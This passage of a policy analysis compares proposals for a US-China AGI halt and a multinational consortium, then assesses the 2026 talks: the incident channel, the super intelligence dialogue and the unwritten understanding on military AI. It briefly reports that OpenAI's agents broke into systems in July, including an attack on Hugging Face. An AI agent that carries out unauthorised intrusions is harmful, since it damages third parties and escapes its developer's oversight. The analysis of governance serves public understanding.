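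That ban is the weakest part of the plan and also the most necessary. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what a few dozen researchers are thinking about. According to the paper, the plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at once. The paper also acknowledges that advances in AI could undermine the plan and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

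Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) instead propose a *Multinational AGI Consortium* (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, jointly support the consortium and share the benefits.

| | MIRI's agreement | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, chip clusters and some research | All advanced AI outside the consortium |
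| How states detect a breach | Tracking chips, checking their use and investigating research | Left open |
| Penalty | Measures that escalate from sanctions to force | Left open |
| Who builds the most powerful AI | Nobody, until it is safe | The consortium |
| What the loser of the race gets | No race while the halt lasts | A share of the benefits |

The last two rows matter because, in the one-shot models, a pause is easier to sustain if the loser is less badly off. MAGIC promises the laggard a share, while MIRI's plan is mainly about how to stop. But the MAGIC proposal explicitly sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and how to enforce it. A joint laboratory also needs more trust than a halt, since American and Chinese researchers would share the knowledge that each government would need to break away and race.

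A workable agreement would probably combine the inspections from the first design with the promise about the future from the second. Neither government has proposed anything close to either design.

### The talks from May to September 2026

The two governments held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks then stopped for two years. When President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

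In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the dialogue should stay a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations, and should leave out export controls and access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with real technical experts, which they thought the Geneva meeting had shown to be necessary. This is sensible advice for keeping a dialogue going, but it deliberately rules out any limit on what either side builds.

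*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported beforehand that the dialogue would be the first official meeting devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September and said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent also hoped to begin work on protocols for rogue AI agents and non-state hackers. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report by Hong Kong's 信報, he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

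Xi arrived in Washington that week, and both governments published results on 26 September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for incidents. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel and puts the next round in November. Because the two governments wrote their texts separately and the texts agree, neither can credibly deny later what it promised.

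The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The two governments disagree more seriously about how to govern AI globally. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to etnet's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. A joint policy towards third countries would require the two governments to reconcile these positions.

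Neither text defines an incident. Experts gave VOA several answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

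Triolo also noted that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. California already requires this, but Congress had not passed a national rule by early December. The July break-in shows why domestic reporting has to come first. OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents' work. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for that week, and Beijing might have taken the attack for an American operation.

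### Shenzhen and the missing November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, which does not necessarily mean that a round of talks would be held there.

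Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against the risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. According to the same account, Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention a round of the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. The United States still hadn't published its own account the following day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

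No public evidence shows that the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent and He, who had led the September session, both attended the leaders' talks, so they may have discussed AI there or on the sidelines. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that on the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade board had held its first meeting, by video, a week earlier. China would have had little reason to publicise that meeting but keep quiet about a successful round on AI. The most likely explanation is that the leaders' conversation replaced the round, and if officials did meet separately, neither side published any results.

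Trump's later remarks add little detail. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on super intelligence. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulations for safety and would work on them together, though not on any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

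The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. The understanding appears in no written statement, as VOA notes, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed more than a week later that neither side had explained how it would work.

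The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Beijing hasn't publicly confirmed this one beyond Xi's general remark about human control. Even a written version would be very hard to verify, since a commander who approves whatever the machine recommends still counts as "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless the two sides defined which decisions humans must make.

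The understanding also concerns how armies use AI, not how companies build it. Both states could honour it completely and still race to AGI.

### How far the talks have got

| What an agreement needs | What the 2026 talks produced |
|---|---|
| An observable limit | None on development, and an unwritten one on military use |
| Detection before a sprint succeeds | A channel for incidents that a government chooses to report |
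| A penalty larger than the gain from cheating | None |
| A way to bind third countries | None, and open disagreement about the United Nations |

The incident channel is mainly useful for preventing a war that neither state wants after an accident, and it has that use whichever game the two states are playing. It would not reveal a secret sprint to AGI, because a state making one would not report it. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

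The talks could still change what each government believes. If both tested their models in similar ways and exchanged the results, Beijing would learn what frightens American researchers, and Washington would learn whether Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, which is the most important unknown in the formal models. A future treaty could also define its limits using the shared tests. So far, Bessent has said only that he expects such exchanges.

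American officials have meanwhile kept describing a race the United States can win. Bessent said in the same interview that the country "must stay ahead", and that frontier American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day and added, "But whoever wins SI wins." A Chinese official who took Trump's remark literally would conclude that Washington sees a large prize for finishing first, and would want much better evidence of restraint than a hotline.

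The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They could write the military understanding into that plan, and define a major military action, without putting either side at a disadvantage in the race. Agreeing to declare their largest data centres would be a slightly bigger concession, but it would be the first step to give either government information about what the other is building.
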